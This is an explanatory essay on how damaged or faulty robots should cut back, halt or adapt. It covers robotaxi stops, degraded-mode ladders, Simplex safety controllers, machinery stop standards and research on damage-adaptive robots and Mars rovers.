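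Koopman is concerned about many robotaxis stopping at once, which could do more harm than the nuisance of one stopped car. He asked what would have happened if thousands had been blocking the roads during an earthquake. Fortune reports that he described stopping and asking for help as the general practice for automated vehicles, so the problem isn't limited to Waymo.

Smith wrote that the "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" might soon become "mitigated", which he considered unfortunate. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on United Nations rules for automated driving, already uses "mitigated risk condition". The new word means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise be, and it doesn't set a minimum level of safety. *ADS* also notes that the UN text doesn't require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or define what an unsafe place is. Statistics based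 on those reports could therefore miss cars that reach the condition by stopping in front of a fire truck.

### Risk while waiting

A stop that is safe for half a minute can be dangerous for half an hour. The expected harm from a response has two parts:

expected harm = harm from getting there + (harm per minute once there × minutes until help arrives)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car stopped in a live lane causes 0.1 units of expected harm a minute. Pulling over adds 0.5 units because the car might hit something on the way, but once parked it causes only 0.01 units a minute. If help takes half a minute, staying put causes 0.05 units of expected harm and pulling over causes about 0.51. If help takes 20 minutes, staying put causes 2 units and pulling over causes 0.7. Pulling over is safer if help will take more than about five and a half minutes.

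On these figures, Waymo's policy of waiting in place was reasonable as long as answers came promptly, but it became the worse choice when the backlog grew. A timer could make the car look for a safe place to park if nobody has answered within a few minutes, though its way may be blocked by then.

The calculation also applies to Cruise's pullover. If a person may be under the car, the manoeuvre might do 50 units of harm instead of 0.5, and staying in the lane would be better for more than nine hours. Both companies' cars responded in ways that were meant to be cautious, but the Cruise car should have stayed where it was, and many of the Waymo cars should have moved out of the way.

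### How far the objection goes

The case against stopping is a strong objection to a rule that every robot should freeze or lose power when something goes wrong. It mostly refines the broader claim that a damaged robot should do less, since an arm that lowers its load, a humanoid that sits down and a drone that lands all give up their normal task.

In the earlier example of a household robot with an unexplained fault, each action had about a 1 in 99 chance of causing harm. If the robot is a humanoid standing among people and needs three actions to sit down, sitting has about a 3 per cent chance of causing harm. Suppose that freezing gives it a 50 per cent chance of falling, and that 1 fall in 5 hurts somebody. Freezing then has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm, so the robot should sit. It should sit even if the damage is known to be severe, because the chance of harm from three actions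 would still be only about 6 per cent. But a robot arm with good brakes and an empty gripper should halt, because it gains almost nothing from three more actions.

The objection holds when a robot must rely on a suspect part or suspect information to reach a safe state. The February drone descended as its designers intended, but it failed to avoid the cart. A humanoid with a false tilt reading may fall over while trying to sit. Cutting back can't remove that risk, so the designer can only choose among bad options. The objection also holds when people depend on what the robot is doing. A robot lifting a patient from a bed has to finish the lift or reverse it, and may need its full strength to do either.

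These accidents are evidence that a halt can do harm, but they give little indication of how often it does, and they don't show that halts usually do harm after physical damage. Waymo's cars had no damage, and the trouble began with the city's power supply. The December drones crashed after a software update, and nobody has published the cause of the Beijing robot's behaviour.

Designers can also make robots that are safer to stop. A household robot with a broad wheeled base and brakes that clamp when the power fails can stop almost anywhere indoors without falling, while a two-legged robot doing the same chores needs working legs to get into a safe position. A buyer who doesn't need the robot to climb stairs may prefer the wheeled one.

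## How should a robot's activity be cut after a fault?

Designers can give a robot a series of degraded modes, each with tighter limits than the one before. The robot switches to a more limited mode as soon as it detects a fault, and returns to less limited modes slowly, as tests or people establish what it can still do safely. This can avoid both the work lost by switching off after every alarm and the harm the robot may do if it carries on at full strength.

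*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several ways to cut back, including lower speed, a smaller workspace, fewer skills and less autonomy. The table adds limits on force, load and time, and applies them, with invented numbers, to a household robot with one arm on a wheeled base.

| | Full operation | Light duty | Supervised work | Testing | Held safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
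| Top hand speed | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0 |
| Top contact force | 100 N | 50 N | 30 N | 20 N | No pushing |
| Workspace | Whole home | At least 1 m from people | One cleared area | Open space, nobody in reach | Present position |
| Load | 5 kg | 1 kg, nothing hot or sharp | 0.5 kg, nothing breakable | None | None, if the robot can put it down |
| Tasks | All | Those it can undo | One at a time | Test movements | None |
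| Time limit | None | 1 day, then a new test | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | None |
| Freedom to act alone | Full | Full, within the limits | A person approves each task | Only tests on a fixed list | May only call for help |
| Trigger | No known fault | Explained fault, small effects | Explained fault, uncertain effects | Located fault of unknown size | Unexplained fault |

A robot whose elbow is locked at a known angle would go on light duty, because its software can allow for the lost reach. A weak motor that has lost somewhere between 2 and 10 per cent of its movement would need testing. Without the time limits, a household might keep running a robot with a worn joint for months under a temporary arrangement.

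If staying still would be dangerous, the robot puts down its load or sits before it enters the held safe state.

### The switching rule

The rule for changing modes can be short:

```
HOLD = 0, TEST = 1, SUPERVISED = 2, LIGHT = 3, FULL = 4
faults = 0

repeat many times a second:
    if a new fault appears:
        faults = faults + 1
        cancel earlier test results and releases
        if the fault is unexplained:
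            mode = HOLD
        else:
            mode = lower of (mode, mode listed for this fault)

    else if mode < FULL:
        if a person has released the next mode:
            mode = mode + 1
            faults = 0
            cancel the release
        else if faults < 3 and the test for the next mode has passed:
            mode = mode + 1
            cancel the test result
```

The robot can lower its activity by several levels at once but raise it only one level at a time, because raising it needlessly may injure someone, whereas the usual result of lowering it needlessly is some lost work. After three faults, the robot can no longer return to a higher level just by passing a test and must wait for a person.

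Climbing one rung at a time also lets each test catch damage that the previous one missed. In the earlier example of an unexplained fault, severe damage was as likely as minor damage, and a test missed 1 severe case in 10. If successive tests miss cases independently, the risk falls quickly:

| Tests passed | Chance that the damage is severe | Risk per action, compared with a healthy robot |
|---|---|---|
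| 0 | 1 in 2 | 101 times |
| 1 | 1 in 11 | 20 times |
| 2 | 1 in 101 | 4 times |
| 3 | 1 in 1,001 | 2.2 times |

If all three tests rely on the same camera and miss the same cases, the risk stays at 20 times the healthy level no matter how many the robot passes. The tests for different rungs should therefore use different measurements where possible.

A person who wants the robot back at work may approve its release without inspecting it. On ordinary machines, people bypass safeguards most often while clearing faults. The robot could ask the person to record what they inspected, and could refuse to increase its activity if a test has failed, even with the person's approval.

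A ladder also adds complexity, which can cause new faults. With five modes, there are 20 possible changes between modes. The rule permits 14 of them (ten drops and four single-step climbs), and designers have to test each one. A simple robot may be safer with three modes.

### How a ladder can go wrong

A degraded mode protects people only under certain conditions, and designers should state those conditions. The light-duty mode in the table assumes the robot can tell when somebody is within a metre. If its camera fails, it could break that limit without detecting it, so it should drop to a lower mode. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to time and communication. A robot should restrict its actions when its data are too old, and give up any ability that depends on a lost connection.

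*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) describes this problem in controllers that software generates from a formal specification. Such a controller guarantees its behaviour only while certain assumptions hold, and once one fails, it may do anything. In the paper's example, a program gives two devices turns on a shared data line, on the assumption that nobody ever locks the line. An earlier repair method dropped that assumption, but also dropped the rule against granting access while the line is locked. A narrower repair assumes only that nobody locks the line while a device is using it, and keeps every guarantee. The paper concerns specifications, not physical damage, but it shows that a controller can sometimes rely on a weaker assumption without losing any of its guarantees.

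The safety monitor that enforces the limits must not depend on the part that may have failed. Hitomi's check on the Sun's position lacked this independence. A second copy of the same program doesn't provide it either. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies share design faults, which are common in learned components, and that different algorithms or kinds of sensor share fewer weaknesses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that the model planning the task should not be able to override local force limits or collision protection.

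A cap on automatic retries limits how often a robot repeats a dangerous action. If severe damage gives each attempt a 1 in 50 chance of causing harm, two attempts carry a 4 per cent risk and ten carry an 18 per cent risk. Each attempt may also worsen the damage. If the fault comes and goes, one attempt will eventually succeed by luck and make the robot look healthy.

Until a test or a person has confirmed its condition, the robot should also not start anything it can't undo. This prevents a false reading from causing lasting harm, as one did when the Cruise car pulled forward with a pedestrian underneath. The rule covers only new actions. A robot that is already pouring boiling water when an alarm sounds should tilt the kettle upright, because the water would keep pouring if the robot froze.

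Finally, someone has to test the protective routines on the robot as it now is. Nobody verified Hitomi's new thruster table before the satellite relied on it. Changing a tool or a load also calls for new tests, since it alters how far an arm travels before it stops. For a fixed braking force F, the stopping distance of a mass m moving at speed v is:

d = mv² / 2F

Suppose an arm behaves like a 3 kg mass at the hand, moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes with a force of 15 N. It stops in 2.5 cm with an empty gripper and in 5 cm with a 3 kg load. If it started braking 3 cm from a person, the empty hand would stop in time but the loaded hand would hit them.

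### Robots that already cut back

Hannibal, the six-legged robot at MIT, shows how a robot can stop using a faulty part and later start using it again. Ferrell, who now publishes as Cynthia Breazeal, gave each sensor a number called its pain level. The level rises when a reading doesn't fit any movement the leg could be making, or when it conflicts with the leg's other sensors. It falls when the readings agree again. Above a threshold, the software treats the sensor as broken and ignores it. One bad reading isn't enough to reach the threshold, so a brief glitch doesn't disable the sensor.

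A dead shoulder or hip motor makes several healthy sensors look broken, because the leg no longer moves as expected. A dead leg processor has a similar effect. Hannibal's software doesn't have to tell these causes apart, because it always disables the leg and makes the robot walk more slowly on the other five. It also marks the disabled leg as permanently touching the ground. Otherwise, the remaining legs might delay their next step while waiting for it to land.

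The leg's pain level then decays slowly. When the level reaches a lower threshold, the robot tries the leg again and either restores it to use or disables it for another period. The gap between the two thresholds keeps a possibly faulty leg from switching on and off repeatedly. Ferrell reports that in tests on ground with holes and drops, Hannibal recovered before its walking became unacceptable. She describes no limit on how often Hannibal may retry a leg. That is reasonable for a robot the size of a bread box, but a large robot that put its weight on a broken leg every few minutes could fall on someone.

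NAO, a small humanoid on two legs, and Pepper, a larger one on wheels, come closer to cutting activity in steps, according to how severe the fault is. According to Maxtronics' *Diagnosis effect*, a negligible fault changes nothing. A serious fault in a joint switches off every motor in that limb and prevents the software from turning them back on. After a critical fault, the robot goes to rest and will not wake up.

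How a robot goes to rest depends on what still works. If an arm motor on Pepper is hot, the arm moves to a safe posture before going limp. If the motor is even hotter, the arm goes limp at once. If a brake is stuck closed, Pepper finds a stable posture using the joints it can still control. If a laser or sonar sensor fails, the robot keeps working but behaves as though an obstacle always blocked that sensor's view. This makes the robot more careful without requiring a new program for the fault.

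A serious sensor fault disables the reflexes that use the sensor, including one that manages falls, but the severity table lists no tighter limit to compensate. The restrictions also last only until the error disappears, so if the fault is intermittent, they could end before anyone has inspected the robot.

*ALMotion*, another version of Pepper's documentation, describes a milder response to some faults. After a wheel fault, the wheels stop and the robot is not allowed to drive, but its arms and head can keep moving. In the Maxtronics version, the same fault sends the whole robot to rest. *ALMotion* says the aim is to prevent harm to people and the robot while affecting the robot's behaviour as little as possible. This difference suggests that even the designers of one robot can disagree about how strong the response to a fault should be.

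Software can fail much as a joint can. Weber and Wotawa, in *Combining Runtime Diagnosis and AI-Planning in a Mobile Autonomous Robot* (2010), tested a control system for a soccer robot, using a simulator in place of the robot's body. When a component crashed, the robot dropped its plan and stood idle while the system restarted the component. If the evidence fitted several explanations, the system restarted every component that might have failed. If a component failed again, the system removed it permanently, and a planning program worked out what the robot could still do.

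The researchers crashed three components in turn and made each restart fail. After the robot lost its obstacle detector, it still tried to score, but used a slower version of each action because a slow collision does less damage. After it lost its kicker, it couldn't score, so it defended by moving between the ball and its own goal. After it lost the program that combined its sensor data, it could do nothing useful.

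Weber and Wotawa also found that a robot may be able to carry out an action but not check the result. Without its ball detector, the robot could still drive up to the ball and close its grabbers, but it couldn't tell whether it had the ball. Their planner therefore needs to reject plans that the robot can't monitor, which matters even more if the object is hot or fragile.

The method has limits that apply to many robots. The robot could do without only three of the nine components, so most crashes would have ended the game. The method also works only if the diagnosis includes the real fault. If it doesn't, the robot goes back to work with the faulty component still running.

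### A simple controller in reserve

The *Simplex architecture* is a widely used way to separate a capable controller from the one that keeps the robot safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the work but is not guaranteed to be safe. A simple safe controller can halt the machine or steer it out of danger. A safety monitor selects which of them is in control. Engineers first proposed the architecture for testing new controllers on machines where a mistake could be dangerous.

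The safe controller can have a narrower job than the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that it only has to keep the machine safe or return it to safety, which makes it simple enough to verify. For a robot that carries drinks, the controller might only be able to brake and lower a tray.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still succeed. Engineers call the set of states from which a controller can bring the machine back to its target a *region of attraction*. The complex controller may keep control as long as the machine can't leave the safe part of this region before the next check. For a robot driving towards a wall, the condition is:

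distance to the wall > vΔt + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed, Δt is the time between checks and a is the braking rate. The formula assumes that the robot doesn't speed up between checks. At 1 m/s, with checks every 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres.

Simplex can protect against undiagnosed faults because its monitor checks where the robot is heading, not which part has broken. But the calculation relies on a model of the robot, which damage can make wrong. If worn brakes halve the braking rate, the robot needs 0.6 metres to stop. A monitor that still used the old stopping distance would switch too late, and the robot would hit the wall at about 0.7 m/s.

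Tests with learned controllers are encouraging but narrow. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot with several safe controllers, whose safe regions are calculated during operation according to the situation. Switching between these controllers speeds up recovery and leaves the complex controller more room to operate. The researchers tested the system on a path-following task, first in a mathematical simulation, then in a more realistic one with effects missing from their model, and finally on a physical robot. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained by simple imitation was driving.

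Path following is a favourable case because a wheeled robot can usually brake without falling or dropping anything. The method also identifies at the design stage how its safe controllers will behave, so it may not cover damage that changes the robot in ways nobody modelled.

A cautious monitor can also interrupt work that was safe. Jäger and colleagues note that the certified region limits the complex controller's freedom, so a region that is too small causes needless switches to the safe controller. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that reduces these switches by passing limited information from the safe controller to the complex one. The link has to be limited because a complex controller that could influence the safe one might pass on its errors.

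Basic Simplex has only two modes. A designer can add intermediate modes by giving the monitor tighter limits after a fault, while keeping the safe controller available in every mode.

### What standards require

Safety standards require a robot to halt after only some faults, not after every fault as some engineers and buyers assume. They also allow several kinds of halt.

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. IEC (2026) includes the 2016 edition, as amended in 2021. The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, explains the categories, and its *Safety Functions Table* shows how the company uses two of them.

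| Stop category | What happens to the power | How the arm stops | Use on a Universal Robots arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its path | A safety limit is exceeded, or a safety-related part of the control system is faulty |
| 1 | Stays on until the arm stops, then goes off | Under control, along its path | Emergency stop |
| 2 | Stays on | Under control | A protective device, such as a light barrier, detects a person |

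The categories describe how a machine stops but don't specify which faults should stop it. Makers have some choice between them. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lets the user set a protective stop to any of three types, which correspond to the three categories. An emergency stop can only be one of the two types that end with the power off.

The type of stop can affect whether a robot keeps hold of its load. On the Universal Robots arm, an emergency stop affects the signals to the gripper, so a gripper that needs a signal to stay closed could drop what it is holding. A protective stop does not affect those signals.

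ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has a new edition from 2025. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part, covers the robot itself. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation, including tools, workpieces and surrounding equipment. Both have clauses on emergency, protective and normal stops, speed-limit monitoring, and restart interlocks. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, notes that the new edition now calls for a safety function for the normal stop.

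Part 1 includes fault detection in its requirements for safety functions and covers malfunctioning components separately, under robot design. This is consistent with Universal Robots' use of a category 0 stop for faults in the safety-related part of the control system, not for every fault. There is a strong reason to halt a robot whose speed monitor has failed, because it has lost the protection that would limit its next error. A worn gripper pad leaves that protection in place, so slower work with lighter loads may be enough.

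So the claim is roughly right for faults in the safety system but too broad for other faults. The European edition describes the standard as one voluntary way to meet the EU's machinery rules, so it isn't a law.

Neither part of ISO 10218 applies to household robots, to robots that serve the public, or to lifting people. Both also exclude the hazards of inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal and acid. A company that builds a robot to carry hot drinks at home can use the standard's methods, but the standard doesn't cover what the robot should do with a full kettle.

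### A slipping shoulder and a full kettle

Suppose a mobile robot is standing beside a seated person and holding a full kettle of boiling water. The kettle weighs 2.7 kg and is 70 cm from the robot's shoulder. The robot has a wheeled base, a column that raises and lowers the arm, a force sensor in the wrist and a gripper that stays shut without power. It also has an angle sensor on each side of the shoulder coupling. The coupling slips, and the two sensors' readings now differ by 3 degrees.

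The software can't yet distinguish a coupling fault from a sensor fault, so the robot goes to the held safe state under the rule. Staying still isn't safe here, because the shoulder brake is on the motor side of the coupling and can lock the motor while the arm continues to slip. If the chance of a serious spill is 1 per cent a minute and help takes 15 minutes, the chance of a serious spill beside the person in that time is about 14 per cent.

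The quickest way to reduce the danger is to ask the person to move back. If they do, a spill will probably only wet the floor, and the robot will have more time. But they may be asleep or unable to move, so the robot also needs a way to put the kettle down without using the shoulder.

| Step | What the robot does | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | Stops with the power on, keeps the gripper shut and asks the person to move back | A camera shows a clear path away from the person |
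| Move away | Rolls back 1 metre at 0.1 m/s, then folds its elbow | The kettle is clear of the person, and an empty counter is within reach |
| Put the kettle down | Drives slowly to the counter and lowers the column at 2 cm/s | The wrist sensor no longer registers the kettle's weight, and the camera shows the kettle standing flat |
| Hold | Opens the gripper, backs away, rests its arm on a support and calls for help | A person inspects the robot and releases it for testing |

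Folding the elbow until the kettle is 35 cm from the shoulder halves the turning force it puts on the coupling, from about 18.5 to 9.3 newton-metres. Opening the gripper is the only step the robot can't undo, so the robot waits for two measurements that don't depend on the shoulder before doing so. If the whole manoeuvre has a 2 per cent chance of causing a spill, it is much safer than waiting 15 minutes beside the person. If something blocks the way back, the robot may have to lower the kettle onto the nearest table instead, or hold still while it calls for help.

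In testing mode, the robot raises and lowers its empty arm in open space while a technician watches. If the sensors still differ by 3 degrees in every position, one of them may have shifted in its mount. If the difference grows, the coupling is slipping. But a worn coupling might still hold an empty arm, so a test without slipping only justifies moving to the next step. In that step, the technician approves lifting a 0.5 kg sandbag over a soft mat, and the coupling slips by another degree.

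The fault now has an explanation, but nobody knows how soon the coupling will fail completely. The robot could do a few approved tasks with light, unbreakable objects, such as moving napkins. Each lift may wear the coupling further, so even these tasks are worth doing only if the household needs them done before the repair.

A new coupling changes the robot again, so the technician recalibrates both sensors and repeats the tests. The robot also has to practise the set-down routine with a kettle of cold water, which weighs nearly the same as a hot one but can't scald anyone. If it passes, it spends a day on light duty before the technician lets it carry boiling water.

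## Can a damaged robot adapt and carry on?

A technician could inspect the household robot with the slipping shoulder and fit a new coupling. But a rover on Mars will never get a new part, and a search robot inside a collapsed building may be out of reach. If such a robot stops and waits for repair, its mission may be over. This is the strongest argument for a fail-active policy, in which a robot carries on with the fault present.

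Briscoe-Martinez, Gautam and colleagues (2026) argue for this policy more generally in *Moving On, Even When You're Broken*. They object that halting causes long downtime and makes the robot depend on human help. They also point out that people carry on with injuries, for example by walking on a sprained ankle or writing with the other hand.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) explain that a damaged robot that doesn't simply stop usually diagnoses its fault and then follows a plan engineers prepared for it. This approach requires expensive sensors, and it fails if the diagnosis is wrong or nobody prepared a suitable plan. A dog that loses a leg learns to walk on three by trial and error, without a prepared plan.

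The comparison with animals also gives some reason for caution. Pain discourages an injured dog from putting weight on a bad leg, but a robot that measures only its walking speed has nothing similar to discourage it from using a damaged one.

### Learning a new model of the body

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built an early robot of this kind at Cornell University in 2006. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and its software started with no information about how the parts fitted together. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. The software then generated 15 models of the body that might explain the readings, and searched for the next movement for which their predictions differed most. After 16 movements, it used the most accurate model to work out a way of walking.

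Suppose one candidate model has a full-length right leg and another has a right leg half as long. Both might predict the same tilt when the robot pushes down with its left leg, but they predict different tilts when it pushes down with its right leg, so pushing down with the right leg shows which model is more accurate.

In 30 runs with the undamaged robot, this method found the correct arrangement of parts 13 times. Two methods that chose movements at random found it 7 and 8 times. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. After another 16 movements, the robot's estimate of the damaged leg's length was wrong by an average of 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the random methods. The leg was actually 9.7 cm long, so even the best estimate was fairly rough, but it was good enough to produce a new gait that moved the robot forward.

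The small number of movements was partly a safety measure. Bongard told Scientific American that a damaged planetary rover couldn't perform hundreds of thousands of trials, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. Much the same worry motivates cutting back. However, the software chose each movement for the information it would provide, not for its safety, and the most informative movement may put weight on the suspect part.

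The method could also account for only some kinds of damage. After the leg broke, the software could change the sizes of the parts in its model of the robot but not how they were connected, so it could not represent a loose joint. It relied on the tilt sensors too, so a false tilt reading would have produced a false model.

### Searching a map of gaits

Cully and colleagues' method lets a damaged robot adapt without identifying what has broken. Their robot had six legs, 18 motors and a depth camera that measured how far it walked. Before any damage, a computer took about two weeks to simulate 40 million ways of walking. It sorted them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, using five levels per leg, and stored the fastest gait of each type in a map. The finished map covered about 13,000 of the 15,625 (5⁶) possible types.

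When the robot's performance drops, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed for five seconds and measures the distance. If the gait is slower than predicted, the software lowers its predictions for similar gaits too. After one trial, the new prediction for an untested gait is roughly:

new prediction = simulated speed − w × shortfall of the tested gait

The weight w depends on how similar the two gaits are. With the settings Cully and colleagues used, w is about 0.75 if the gaits differ by a quarter in one leg's contact time, and about 0.06 if one gait keeps a leg on the ground all the time and the other never uses it.

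Suppose the robot has lost a leg, and the first gait it tries reaches 0.04 m/s instead of the predicted 0.32, a shortfall of 0.28. The predicted speed of a similar gait, simulated at 0.30 m/s, drops to 0.30 − 0.75 × 0.28 = 0.09 m/s. The prediction for a very different gait, simulated at 0.28 m/s, drops only to about 0.26, so the robot is more likely to try that one next. The search also slightly favours gaits whose speed is uncertain. It ends when a tested gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted.

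The table compares the typical speed of the gaits the robot found with that of a standard gait in which three legs move at a time.

| Condition of the robot | Standard gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

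With one leg shortened by half, the robot walked as fast as it had with the standard gait before the damage. Across the four kinds of damage, the search typically took 66 seconds and 8 trials, and nearly always took less than 134 seconds and no more than 16 trials.

In another test, an eight-jointed arm had to drop a ball into a bin, with 14 kinds of damage and 15 runs of each. It succeeded in every run with 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60 and 80 per cent of runs with the other two. In those two cases, the map didn't include the positions that would have worked. A robot that relies on this method can't adapt if its map contains no suitable behaviour.

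These results are strong evidence that a robot can regain lost abilities quickly without a diagnosis, but they provide much less evidence about safety. Some damage could make the walking robot flip over during a trial, and the software then recorded a distance of zero, which made a fall count as no worse than standing still. Cully and colleagues compared their method with alternatives in simulation partly because doing so on the real robot would have repeatedly worn it out or broken it.

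Each trial also lasted only five seconds, which is long enough to measure speed but too short to show whether a limping gait will overload the remaining legs after an hour.

### Planning around damaged joints

DEFT, a method by Briscoe-Martinez and colleagues, plans a path for a damaged arm without first making trial movements. It uses a diffusion model, like the diffusion policies mentioned earlier, to produce the whole path at once. For an arm with seven joints, the model receives 28 numbers describing the damage, four for each joint: the lowest and highest angles it can reach and its speed limit in each direction. The model also receives the start and goal positions and the type of movement required.

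The researchers trained the model on paths from ordinary planning programs. For each path, they invented damage that still left the path possible, such as a shoulder that could turn only slightly further than the path required. They then tested DEFT in simulation on about 4,700 combinations of locked, restricted and slowed joints. They also tested it on a real arm, with ten runs each of putting an object in a drawer and wiping a whiteboard.

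| Test | DEFT | Ordinary planning programs |
|---|---|---|
| Free movement between two positions, simulated | 99.58% | 42.40% |
| Straight movement with the hand held level, simulated | 46.42% | 30.93% |
| Drawer task, real arm | 10 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |
| Whiteboard task, real arm (average score out of 1) | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The result for free movement is less impressive than it looks. A path counted as successful if it began at the start, ended at the goal and stayed within the damaged joints' limits. DEFT's last step moves any value outside those limits back inside them, then writes in the correct start and goal, so the method enforces most of what the test measures. In simulation, a version that received no information about the damage came within about 1 to 2 percentage points of the full one overall. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the ordinary planners received the damaged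 joints' limits, and the comparison was unfair if they didn't.

Straight, level movement is a harder test because DEFT has to learn how to keep the hand level and can't just correct the path at the end. DEFT failed this test more than half the time. Some of the failures were probably unavoidable, since the researchers checked that the start and goal were suitable but not that a path existed between them. Many household jobs need this kind of movement, including pushing a drawer shut and carrying a full cup.

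The tests on the real arm give better evidence that the information about damage is useful. Without that information, the arm completed the drawer task in only 6 of 10 runs. But that version also lacked the step that fixes the start and goal, so the test can't separate the two effects. The full version succeeded in all ten runs, which is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent.

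In both kinds of test, the researchers imitated damage by limiting the joints of a working arm. A worn joint might also slip, overheat or get worse during the task. DEFT needs each joint's limits as input, and the researchers leave real-time fault detection for future work. DEFT therefore suits an elbow that locks at a known angle but not the household robot's slipped coupling, which doesn't change the joint's limits.

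The researchers also didn't measure harm to the surroundings. They defined success in simulation without mentioning collisions with other objects, and on the real arm a dropped object only lowered the task score. One precaution would be to check each planned path in software before the arm moves. If the model of the damage was right, the arm would then halt rather than spill something by following a path that tilted the hand or broke a joint limit.

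### Two damaged rovers on Mars

Briscoe-Martinez and colleagues begin their case with two Mars rovers, Opportunity and Curiosity. After engineers restricted them, both kept working for years with damaged arms.

The Mars rover Opportunity landed in January 2004 for a three-month mission. On 25 November 2005, the motor that swung its arm from side to side stalled while the arm was folded under the rover's deck. Engineers applied a higher voltage, which moved the motor slightly, and planned more tests before deciding how to drive with the arm, according to *NASA's Mars Rover Opportunity Moves Stalled Robotic Arm*. *NASA's Opportunity Rover Flexes Robotic Arm* reports that they later unfolded the arm and placed an instrument on a rock again.

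The engineers diagnosed a broken wire in the motor's windings. The motor still worked with extra current, but if it failed completely while the arm was folded away, the arm would be stuck there permanently. JPL's *Opportunity's Arm in 'Hover-Stow' Position* (2006) reports that in January 2006 the engineers began holding the arm above the rover's deck on short, smooth drives, so that it would remain usable if the motor failed. They still folded the arm away on longer or rougher drives because the raised position gave less protection.

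JPL's *Shoulder Motor Balks on Opportunity Rover's Robotic Arm* adds that the team began unfolding the arm at the end of each day's drive instead of leaving it folded overnight. On 14 April 2008, the motor barely managed to unfold the arm before stalling again. Opportunity was backing out of a patch of sand at the time, and the team kept it there while they tested the motor. Project manager John Callas said the rover was "stable and safe in its current situation" and that nothing was urgent.

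The rover stayed put for six weeks, according to The Planetary Society's *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update*. The team then cleared it to drive again, but with its arm permanently unfolded in front. If the shoulder motor failed completely, the arm would still have four working joints.

On 1 December 2016, the mechanism that pushes Curiosity's drill forward failed to move. The rover detected the fault and stopped using its arm. Lakdawalla (2017), in *Curiosity's balky drill*, explains that the rover's software lets cameras and weather instruments keep working after an arm fault, so Curiosity already had a degraded mode.

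Engineers then stopped Curiosity from driving as well as from moving its arm, because shaking the drill might have affected the diagnosis, according to JPL's *Curiosity Rover Team Examining New Drill Hiatus* (2016). They also tried their tests on a matching rover on Earth before running them on Mars.

The drill's brake had two separate electromagnets to release it, and the mechanism stalled the same way with either one. This suggested that something was blocking the brake itself. The repair would clearly take months, so the team let Curiosity drive on and do other science between tests.

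In March 2017, the rover vibrated a scoop of sand for about 20 minutes to sieve it, as it had done several times since the fault without obvious effect. Engineers then found that the drill mechanism was working much worse, and they stopped all sampling. The timing doesn't prove that the vibration caused the decline, but Lakdawalla reports that the team treated such activity as a risk from then on. A task that seems unrelated to a fault, and has been harmless before, may still make the damage worse.

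The team began to develop a drilling method that hardly needed the broken mechanism. Engineers would extend the drill fully, leave it there and use the arm to push it into the rock. They fully extended it in August 2017 by working the brake repeatedly and pointing the drill at the sky, so that gravity might help release the brake.

Curiosity's drill touched the ground on 17 October 2017 for the first time in ten months, but only to measure sideways forces that might jam it in a rock, according to JPL's *Mars Rover Step Toward Possible Resumption of Drilling* (2017). JPL's *Drilling Success* (2018) reports that the rover drilled a hole 5 cm deep and collected a sample on 20 May 2018. The previous successful drilling was 562 Martian days earlier, or about 19 months on Earth, according to the Planetary Society's *Curiosity update, sols 2027-2092*. The rover then used a new method to deliver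 rock powder to both of its laboratories.

Both cases support the claim that a damaged robot can do useful work, but not that it should carry on as before while the fault is unexplained. People did most of the adapting, with a test rover and plenty of time, so the cases provide little evidence on whether a robot should invent a new method by itself. Faster adaptation could still be valuable, because Curiosity spent most of the long delay driving across Mars unable to drill into the rocks it passed.

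### Trial and error within limits

A damaged robot that adapts by trial and error is still acting while damaged. Using the invented figures given earlier for an unexplained fault, eight trials would have about an 8 per cent chance of causing harm if each were as risky as an ordinary action. The argument for cutting back therefore applies to adaptation too, unless the trials are much safer than the robot's normal work.

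A damaged robot can often try out new movements safely. A small six-legged robot on an empty floor doesn't have far to fall, and a robot arm can try movements in open space with nothing in its grip. But a 60 kg humanoid that tries eight new ways of walking might fall several times, so it would need a harness or a padded floor, neither of which it would have in a home kitchen.

The five-minute testing mode described earlier would be long enough for this kind of search, since eight trials of eight seconds each take just over a minute. Its speed limit is a bigger obstacle, because a movement that works slowly may fail at normal speed, and some gaits work only with momentum. It is important here too that the software cannot change the limits, since a program that searches only for speed may select a dangerous behaviour because it is the fastest.

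Cully and colleagues' robot depended on an undamaged camera, just as the simulated wheeled robots that scored their own performance depended on an undamaged sensor. If a fall had broken a leg and also knocked the camera out of alignment, the robot might have settled on a gait that only seemed to work.

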